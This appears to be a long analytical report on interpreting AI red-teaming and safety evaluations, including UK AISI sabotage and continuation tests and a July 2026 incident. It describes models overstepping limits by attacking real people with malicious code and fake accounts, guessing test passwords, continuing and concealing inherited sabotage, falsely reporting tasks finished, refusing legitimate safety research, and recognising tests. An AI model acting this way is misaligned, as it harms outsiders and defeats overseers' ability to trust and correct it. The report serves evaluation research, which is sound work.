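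The success rate also depends on the instructions testers receive. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and found that organisers had given testers widely differing instructions. They then adapted the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, gave each to the same AI attacker, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4% without them. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%).

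The 45 versions came from only five sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets could explain the apparent effects of examples and definitions. The experiment gives firmer evidence about the choice of harm, which the researchers varied deliberately. Changing the broad type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). Effects this moderate wouldn't give a vulnerable agent a clean record over hundreds of attempts, but they might over 14. Feffer and colleagues also point out that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions never mentioned.

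The software that connects a model to its tools can influence a test as much as the model does, according to research by Lasso reported in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026). A product's safeguards can also change which model is being tested. In its injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a product feature that can pass a blocked request to the older Opus 4.8. That is a sensible way to test the product, but a company that uses Fable 5.1 without the feature shouldn't rely on the result.

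Two testers can disagree even about which model is safer. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, the attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.6 Luna, more often against GPT-5.6 Terra and most often against GPT-5.6 Sol. The order is reversed in the results that Schneier quotes, where attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, Terra 30.4% and Luna 43.9%. The tests differed in several ways, including the number of attempts, but a company choosing among the three for its mailbox would pick Luna based on OpenAI's tests and Sol based on the results Schneier quotes.

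### Testing the testers

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also runs samples known to contain the virus, to check that the test can detect it. Testers of agents could do the same with a reference model, one known to misbehave. Ideally, someone would plant faults in a model, keep them secret from the testers, and count how many the testers find. The share found would be the detection rate used in the likelihood ratio.

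Nasr and colleagues did something similar without planting faults. Human contestants collectively broke every one of a subset of scenarios and defences, so all were breakable. An automated search broke 69% of them. If that rate held elsewhere, a failed search would cut the odds that a scenario was breakable to 31% of their previous value. That is useful evidence, but a tester who relied on the search alone would miss nearly a third of the breakable scenarios.

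A detection rate measured on one model may not hold for another, as the results of Kurakin and colleagues show. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each target resisted.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
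| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

An attacker that usually succeeds against one model can still miss weaknesses in another. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke 91% of the scenarios when tested against Kimi K3 as a reference model, and a team might reasonably conclude from this that it had a good test. But the same attacker broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, while a stronger attacker broke 13 with the same number of attempts and 34 with a larger budget. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash also broke none, though Gemini 3.8 Flash broke about 1% in a separate set of runs.

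A reference model is therefore useful only if it is about as hard to break as the agent in question. A model that almost anyone can break is enough to show that the test basically works, for example that the attacks reach the agent and the scoring recognises a success, but not that the test would find a robust agent's rarer weaknesses.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task, to separate a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its knowledge of what is dangerous. They also switched off Google's external defences. The 34 broken scenarios therefore don't show that Gemini 4 Argon does harm a third of the time under attack. An agent that follows a harmless planted instruction might still refuse to forge an email. The experiment is strong evidence about how much the attacker matters, but weaker evidence about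 whether the model would refuse harmful acts.

### What a stated effort can support

Nobody can show that an agent would resist unlimited effort, but for some purposes it is enough to show that it resists as much effort as its likely attackers would make. If an expert needs three weeks to make the agent forge an email, a fraudster who sends the same message to 10,000 addresses won't find out how. The company could then claim that seven experts with 144 hours, full freedom to revise their attacks and a view of the agent's tool calls failed to make it forge a sender, and that the people who attack this mailbox will probably try less hard. A reader can check this claim and dispute a particular part of it.

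Computer security researchers usually reject this kind of reasoning. Like Nasr and colleagues, they conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of resources. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence isn't truly secure if a day's work on a cluster of rented processors can break it. That seems the right standard for an agent that guards state secrets or a bank's transfers. But applying it to every office mailbox would rule out safeguards that stop most of the fraud people actually attempt. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that screening programs are useful in practice against unsophisticated attackers.

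To support a bounded claim, the company has to consider what an attack is worth as well as what it costs. Suppose finding a working attack costs $20,000 and a forged email earns a fraudster $5,000. Attacking one company loses money. But if 100 companies use the same agent and the attack works on half of them, it brings in $250,000. The claim is safest when the agent's set-up is unusual or a successful attack earns little, and weakest when many companies use the same agent with the same settings.

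The company must also say what would count as a failure. According to Heal Security, Anthropic claimed that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours of testing before its release. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Within days of the release, a tester known as Pliny the Liberator said he had used several cooperating agents to get past the model's safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5, saying that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest held only general information from public sources.

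A handful of bad outputs doesn't refute the claim if it was that nobody would find a universal jailbreak, but readers who took it to mean that the safeguards would hold may feel misled. The 1,000-hour figure also doesn't show how skilled the testers were or how many attempts they made. The mailbox company has an easier task because an email either goes out under a false name or doesn't, and the company could describe its testers in a few sentences.

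A bounded claim will need renewing more often as AI attackers improve. Kurakin and colleagues found that models that did well on a separate test of finding and exploiting software flaws also tended to be better at hijacking agents. A company that had used the three earlier Gemini models to attack Gemini 4 Argon could truthfully have reported that it resisted in all 100 scenarios. But anyone who can use Gemini 4 Argon as an agent may also be able to use it as an attacker, so the attack effort the company had described as strong would have been out of date by the time the agent was in use.

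## Whether the test resembled the situations that matter

A clean result applies only to situations like the one the testers chose. Seven experts could spend 144 hours posing as hostile strangers without learning what the company's agent does when nobody is attacking it and an ordinary task turns out to be very hard. No model sabotaged its work in two rounds of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but in July 2026, agents attacked real people in a different set of the institute's tests.

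### Research assistants with a chance to cheat

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with safety research, and a model that deliberately did this work badly could make its successors less safe. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for this kind of sabotage: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

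Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model, the evaluator, simulated the user's messages and the output of every command the assistant ran. The researchers built the set-up on Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, and made it imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They varied the purpose and method of the research, whether a user was present, and whether the research would change the assistant's own model. For example, an assistant might have to write training data that would weaken its own tendency to preserve itself, and it could sabotage the job by writing poor data.

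Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people read a sample of these and found that all were false alarms, usually because the model had given a reasonable explanation for a less than ideal choice. The researchers acknowledge that the grader was hard to tune without a confirmed case of sabotage. They also had no reference model known to sabotage research, so it is unclear what share of real sabotage the grader would have caught.

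Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the research. They objected that a model's self-preservation can be worth keeping, that an AI shouldn't help to train itself, or that the changes were too sweeping to make without human approval. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused far less. A refusal is a good result when testers ask a mailbox agent to forge an email, but in a sabotage test it removes a trial, because an assistant that declines the work has no chance to sabotage it. The clean result therefore rests on fewer opportunities for sabotage than a reader would expect from the number of scenarios.

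Some refusals were caused by the way the test worked. The researchers had told the evaluator to get the assistant to "sneakily sabotage the task", and the evaluator sometimes turned a harmless task into a dubious one. For instance, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training the model to solve homework problems instead of teaching. But Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests, when one of the researchers asked for help formatting the scenario descriptions.

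When no user was present, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often reported a task as finished without attempting it. An automatic message then told them to continue. After two or three of these messages they occasionally did the work, though nobody had given them a new argument. As with Ash, the number of refusals a tester records depends on when the tester stops.

### Sabotage that someone else began

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round of tests with 297 scenarios and four newer models: pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, plus Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to complete each task alone. Again, none of them sabotaged the research unprompted, so the upper bound on the rate is about 1% if the scenarios are independent. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so they had a real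 opportunity for sabotage in nearly every scenario. This makes the absence of sabotage by those two models stronger evidence than the first study could provide.

But four zeros can't show which model is safest, so the institute added a continuation test, in which a separate model writes a realistic record of an assistant sabotaging a project. The researchers cut the record off partway and present it to the model under test as its own earlier work. The model can then report and correct the problem, or continue the sabotage.

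| Model | Began sabotage itself | Continued sabotage it inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | never | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | never | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | never | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | never | never |

Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. When the inherited record contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's output disagreed with its own reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If those rates held for all cases of continued sabotage, Mythos Preview would have concealed sabotage in about 1 in 22 of the records it inherited, and each of the other two in fewer than 1 in 300. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

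The unprompted test gives more direct evidence about whether a model will start to sabotage research, but it can easily miss a rare event. The continuation test begins after sabotage has started and checks whether the model continues it, which happens often enough to measure. To estimate the rate of sabotage in actual use from the 7% figure, a company would also have to know how often its agent takes over work that has already been sabotaged, which the test doesn't measure.

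This happens outside the laboratory. In case 10 of *Agents of Chaos*, Ash passed its compromised document to another agent. An agent that takes over a correspondence after a stranger has fooled its predecessor is in much the same position. UK AISI adds that models which continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in untested situations, though it considers this link unclear.

The institute calls its null result "not sufficient to conclude that models will never undermine safety work" in real conditions, because it tested a limited number of scenarios and the models may have behaved differently when they recognised a test. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which summarises the first study, adds that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it was confident of success. Running more scenarios wouldn't rule this out if the model doubted its chances in all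 of them.

### What a model mentions and what it can tell

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a test that finds no misbehavior. Researchers measure this awareness by searching the model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested, or by asking the model directly whether a piece of work came from a test.

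In tests by Souly and colleagues, Opus 4.5 mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before acting. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% with reasoning. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 didn't suspect a test.

These figures are hard to interpret even when the reasoning is visible. A model may say it might be in a test and then carry on as though everything were real, or it may recognise a test without mentioning it. The evaluator could also affect the figures by returning to an earlier point in the conversation and trying again when an assistant voiced suspicion. The final version of a conversation therefore contains fewer such remarks than the discarded ones, so Souly and colleagues averaged over all versions.

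To find out whether models can recognize a test when asked, the researchers took real coding tasks that the institute's staff had done with Claude Code and repeated them in the simulation. They showed a model one real record and one simulated record and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Evidently, the models couldn't reliably recognize the test from its simulated surroundings.

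Models reliably distinguished the sabotage scenarios from real work, however, often remarking that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, meaning that the task prompted it rather than an unconvincing environment. In the later round, all four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

That finding is slightly less damaging than it sounds. The real records came from ordinary coding, so a model could score well by labelling all high-stakes work a test, even if it could not tell a staged high-stakes task from a genuine one. Souly and colleagues point out that if a model receives the same kinds of tasks in real use, it should be equally likely to take them for tests there, and the test would still represent its behaviour fairly. This defence works only if such tasks arise in real use and the model has no other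 way to distinguish them from staged ones. A real research project may last for months and leave traces that a simulation lacks.

Evaluation awareness matters less for a company testing whether its mailbox agent resists strangers. Hostile messages arrive in real mailboxes, and an agent that suspects a test has much the same reason to refuse as one that suspects fraud. Doug named both possibilities when it refused the fake Andy. The company could also use the institute's method by running old correspondence through its test system and asking the model to pick out the real threads. If the model does no better than chance, at least the test system isn't what reveals the test.

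### Real targets in July 2026

The institute also measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks by giving an agent a simulated network and asking it to find a protected piece of data inside. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of such challenges by seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model than Mythos Preview, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%).

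In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to an unrelated public software project. It used fake accounts to press the maintainer, a real person, to accept the code. After an outsider warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent insisted that it was harmless. The maintainer never accepted it, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. But according to the institute, attempts in several cases failed only because people were vigilant.

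Nobody had tried to make Mythos 5 misbehave. It received a legitimate task and chose a harmful way of doing it, so there was no harmful request for it to refuse. A company therefore can't learn anything about this kind of failure from its agent's refusal rate, however precisely measured.

The conditions were unusual. To measure the most the models could do, UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the 10 runs with these instructions. The mistake doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because UK AISI also found unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

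Willison (2026) considers the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but the five other models in the exercise attacked nobody in a total of 44 runs. They averaged about nine runs each, which is too few to rule out that any one of them misbehaves as often as Mythos 5. A model that did would have about a 1 in 8 chance of getting through nine runs without an incident.

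It would be wrong to say that the July incident refuted the sabotage results. The two exercises had almost nothing in common.

| | Sabotage tests | July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven Claude models and GPT-5 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Task | Help with AI research | Find data in a simulated network |
| Surroundings | Simulated throughout | Live internet, with cyber filters off |
| Failure | Deliberately doing the task badly | Attacking outsiders to get the task done |

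The earlier null result had never covered this case, because the model, the task and the safeguards all differed. The failures are also nearly opposite, since a sabotage test checks whether a model works against its assignment, and Mythos 5 pursued its assignment too hard. Even a perfect sabotage test would not have flagged what Mythos 5 did in July. The institute hadn't claimed that its sabotage results showed that recent Claude models don't harm people, and that conclusion would have been wrong.

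Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents from the company's own testing, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

Anthropic's first search for these incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of records that also involved internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the four known incidents was a small check on that null result, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four.

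### Replaying the attack

In October 2026, the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of what Mythos 5 had done. They shared findings while they worked but used different methods. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's experiments, in which a model simulated the responses to every action and nothing reached the internet.

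One experiment resumed the July attack partway through. On a long task, the software around an agent periodically replaces its working record with a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words, such as "persona" where it referred to a real person. They added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the exercise. They ran nine versions of the summary 25 times each on every model, and also asked each model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

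With about four added statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements added. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would normally appear in the instructions and might carry less weight in a summary.

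Other models showed the same gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, along with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 was the one model in the main comparison that never continued the attack. Still, a company shouldn't treat an agent's answers about what is harmful as evidence of what the agent will do during a task.

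The other experiment measured how often models would start such an attack. It reused 100 simulated cyber challenges from the institute's pre-release testing of GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, so the model started out stuck, much as Mythos 5 had been in July. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its reasoning.

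| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
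| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 usually declined because an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed attacks but mostly failed to launch them because something got in the way, which is inability rather than refusal. In the resumed attack, where much of the preparation was already done, GPT-5.5 often continued. Five hundred clean runs are therefore weak evidence of what GPT-5.5 would do when an attack is easier, though a company that didn't read the reasoning would have thought them excellent evidence.

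The 8% figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of working memory before finishing 153 of its 200 runs. For Opus 5.5, the upper bound is about 1% if all 300 runs were independent, but about 3% if the three runs of each scenario always came out the same.

Anthropic's analysis reached a similar conclusion. According to XenoSpectrum, both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared and saw far less of the behaviour in newer ones. Models attacked less often when they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once an attack was under way. Anthropic also examined the eight other July runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded its permitted limits. In six, it repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the test, and in five it tried to influence AI code reviewers.

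These results support the idea behind the continuation test, because the models were much more willing to finish an attack than to start one. An agent's own summary of its earlier work can put it in the position of finishing an attack, even without another agent or an attacker. UK AISI found that in July some agents also discovered and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind.

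### Better training or a recognised test

Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, and they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend) was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was at least partly an alignment test. Both rates were much higher for the newer models.

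The improvement could therefore come from better training, from recognition of the test, or from both. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested. Anthropic has an obvious interest in crediting its training, but it also knows how it trained the models, and the institute acknowledges that it doesn't know this.

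There is some direct evidence that models recognised they were being tested. After reading transcripts of the resumed attack, Järviniemi and colleagues think that Opus 5.5's better behaviour may partly reflect its more frequent remarks about being tested, since these generally preceded a decision not to attack. However, the newer models mostly gave scope or harm as their reason for stopping. Good training should produce such reasons, but a model trying to pass a test might also give them.

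Recognition would have to be nearly universal to explain the whole improvement. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, in 60% of runs. If it recognises the test in a share r of runs, its attack rate is:

0.60 × (1 − r)

Recognition alone would bring the rate down to Opus 5's 1% only if r were about 98%. Recognition could be that common, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the models in the later sabotage round could reliably identify the scenarios when asked. But a mixture of better training and recognition seems more likely than recognition alone.

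A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well, so the test underestimates its misbehaviour. But a model that only believes its targets are simulated may see no harm in attacking them, which makes the test overestimate its misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might have held back if it had believed the targets were real.

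Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure of alignment even when the model claims that nobody would be hurt, because models also make this claim when it is false. In July, for example, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as personas. OpenAI has reported that its models suspect a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work is real.

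Mythos 5's grounds for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it treated the year, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which would have made it acceptable to carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, though they describe their evidence as indirect.

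Poor reasoning like this can also cause a safeguard that reads it to fail. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

An experiment could separate the two explanations for the newer models' restraint by changing whether a model recognizes the test, without changing the model itself. For example, researchers could tell Mythos 5 that it is in a test of its alignment. If its attack rate fell from 60% to nearly zero, recognizing a test would be enough to produce a difference as large as the one between Mythos 5 and the newer models, though this wouldn't show that recognition was what restrained the newer models. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't isn't enough to separate the explanations, because a model may become suspicious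 when it is considering an attack.

To test whether better training explains the result, the researchers would have to revise the scenarios until Opus 5.5 could no longer tell them from real cyber exercises, even when asked, and then run them on both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5, the reference model. If Opus 5.5 still attacked nobody, better training would be the natural explanation. But if Mythos 5 stopped attacking too, that would mean the changes had made the scenarios less tempting.

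Such an experiment would need few runs to detect a large effect. A model that attacked 60% of the time would have only a 1% chance of getting through five independent runs without attacking. Making the scenarios convincing is harder. The live internet would be the most realistic setting, but Mythos 5 found real people to attack there. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each test.

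## Which failures get published, and how they are read

A company that can't afford to run hundreds of campaigns will look for other people's results, but published results are not a fair sample of the tests people have run. Someone who breaks a well-known agent can post the result, present it at a conference or claim a bounty, while someone who tries for a week and fails usually has nothing to publish.

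Developers have the opposite incentive, because a test that finds no misbehavior helps to sell a model. They also like to show that their models rarely refuse legitimate work. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests how often 19 models refuse biological research prompts, notes that developers openly compete on this and that no shared evidence supports their claims about scientific tasks. Developers sometimes publish their own bad news, as Anthropic did when its models broke into outsiders' systems, but readers can't assume that they publish all of it.

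### Ten teams and one agent

Suppose ten teams test the same agent. Each team makes 50 independent attempts to get it to forge an email, and each attempt has a 1% chance of working. A team has a 61% chance of seeing no forgery (0.99^50 = 0.605). In a typical outcome, six teams see no forgeries, three see one and one sees two. A reader's conclusion about the agent depends on which teams report their results.

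| Who reports | Attempts on record | Failures on record | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten teams | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Only the six clean teams | 300 | 0 | 0%, with an upper bound just under 1% |
| Only the four teams that saw a failure | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Any team, but only its successful attempts | 5 | 5 | 100% |

If only the teams that saw no misbehavior report their results, the upper bound narrowly excludes the true rate, and testing by more teams makes the error worse. With 100 teams, about 60 would report a total of some 3,000 clean attempts, giving an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

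A reader who knows how many teams started can correct for much of this bias. Suppose six teams out of ten each report 50 attempts in which the agent never misbehaved, and the other four report nothing. If p is the chance of misbehavior per attempt, the best estimate comes from solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.6, which gives about 1%. This assumes that all four silent teams saw the agent misbehave, though some may have lost interest instead. Kaur recommends that testers register their harm categories, sampling plans and decision criteria in advance, as medical researchers do for drug trials. A public register would also show how many tests never led to a report. *Agents of Chaos* includes no such count because its researchers didn't document every unsuccessful attempt.

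### What developers disclose

Kaur reviewed nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result in them included both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. Kaur doesn't identify it, though the Claude 2 report's figure of four prompts out of 328 fits the description. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how far the trials depended on one another.

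The review is preliminary and includes nothing from 2026. Developers now publish attack rates to two decimal places, but readers still need the number of trials to work out an upper bound on the true rate.

Kaur proposes a 22-entry reporting template for developers to complete for each model and each kind of harm before using a null result in a safety argument. The table uses invented figures to show how the mailbox company might fill in the main entries.

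| Entry | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Harm | The agent sends email under another person's name at a stranger's request |
| Procedure and trial unit | Hired testers adapt their attacks; one campaign is one trial |
| Trials and failures | 5 campaigns, 0 failures |
| Upper bound | 45% per campaign |
| How often the testers break a model known to misbehave | 70% of campaigns |
| How often they break an acceptable model | At most 20% of campaigns |
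| Likelihood ratio | (0.3 / 0.8)^5, or about 1 in 135 |

The upper bound and the likelihood ratio are both correct, even though the evidence looks weak by the first and strong by the second. Five clean campaigns are strong evidence against an agent that these testers would break 70% of the time, but they don't rule out one that the testers would break 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio compares only two possible success rates, so a company that reports it without the upper bound would hide the rates in between.

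Kaur seems optimistic in saying that the template requires no data a laboratory doesn't already have. By Kaur's own account, the rate for acceptable models is hard to estimate, and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare test prompts with. The counts, the trial unit and the upper bound, however, take almost no effort to report. The template also omits the provider's filter, the rule for scoring a failure, the agent's software and the date of the test, any of which can change the result.

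### Publishing what didn't work

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) treat failed attempts as results. They point out that automated attack tools usually save the attacks that worked without recording why they worked. If a saved attack later fails on an updated agent, nobody can tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack no longer fits the agent.

Their own system used one AI agent to attack others. The target agents ran on three models and two coding programs, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which made 18 combinations across three sets of tasks. Before each attack, the system had to record why the attack should work and what observation would prove that explanation wrong. It then classified the explanation as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive.

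Mao and colleagues kept 117 explanations that had passed repeated tests. They also list how many ideas failed in each combination and the main reason. These counts range from 1 to 36 and total 269, more than twice the number of explanations kept. With this list, a later tester can avoid repeating those ideas, and a company can see what kinds of attack its agent's clean record covers.

The 269 can't all be counted as failed attacks, though. Sometimes the agent refused, and sometimes it never read the planted text. In other cases it did the harmful thing, but not for the predicted reason, so the researchers rejected the explanation. The tables give only the dominant pattern for each combination, so a reader can't separate these cases.

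Mao and colleagues also found that a test can produce a null result by accident. In one set of tasks, the scoring checked whether records had changed in simulated business systems, such as a hospital's. Agents that still had their usual tools tended to work on the problem elsewhere or ask the user a question, so the records stayed the same. The researchers call this "a false zero that looks like a refusal". They removed those tools so that the agent could act only where the scoring would detect it.

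### The model or the filter

A provider's filter can also produce what looks like a refusal by the model. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard, and recorded whether the model or the filter refused. When they asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether the routine tasks were acceptable, 60% ended in a refusal, and two-thirds of those refusals came from OpenAI's filter. When they asked the model to carry out the tasks, the filter blocked 40% and the model declined 4%.

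That 4% is a share of all the tasks, including those the filter had already stopped. The model declined about 7% of the tasks that reached it. Nobody knows what it would have done with the tasks the filter stopped.

These refusals were also poor evidence that the agents recognised danger. Nearly every combination of model and agent software refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the routine tasks, which contained more of the terms that trigger a filter. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused no requests containing forty digits written without spaces, but refused 44% of requests containing the same digits with spaces between them.

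A filter can make an agent look less capable of carrying out an attack than it is. In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and exploit security flaws in 13 Android apps. Anthropic's filter blocked the agent at least once in 24 of 96 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 42 of 99 with Opus 5, even though the researchers had the company's verified access for security work. When a block stopped an agent from finishing its attack, the run counted as a failure to break the app. Agents still succeeded in 11 of the 66 affected runs, because they had already saved a working attack or carried on after the block. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how the two models would have done without the filter.

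Researchers count these blocks in different ways. In a biology test where refusing a dangerous request earns a point, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts both provider blocks and empty replies as refusals. An empty reply could be a technical fault, in which case the model earns a point without having refused. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments, recorded 3,696 provider refusals, all from four Claude models. It reports scores with and without those refusals, so readers can see how much the filter affects the results.

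The difference affects what the mailbox company can claim. Suppose it sends its agent 200 independent hostile messages and no forged email goes out. If the model refused all 200, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.5%. If a filter blocked 150 of them, the model faced only 50, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 5.8%. The 1.5% bound still holds for the filter and model together, but it no longer applies if the provider relaxes the filter or the company gets the same model from a service without one.

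Tests run with the filter switched off, like the UK institute's cyber tests, assess the model alone rather than the whole product. A clean result is then direct evidence about the model's own refusals, but a failure, such as Mythos 5's in July, doesn't show how often the filtered product would fail.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The same outputs can look safe or unsafe depending on who scores them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition or left it to an automated judge.

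The researchers then gave eight automated judges the same responses from two older open models under attack, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The attack success rate for Llama 3's 520 responses was 1.9% according to one judge and 7.7% according to another. Llama 2 was the more vulnerable model by the first judge's scores but the less vulnerable by the second's. A human annotator found little difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

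Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of harm. An obviously absurd fake news story counts as a success if the judge only checks that the model didn't refuse, but not if the story has to be capable of misleading someone. Sometimes the judge is wrong, as when one flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a judge scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

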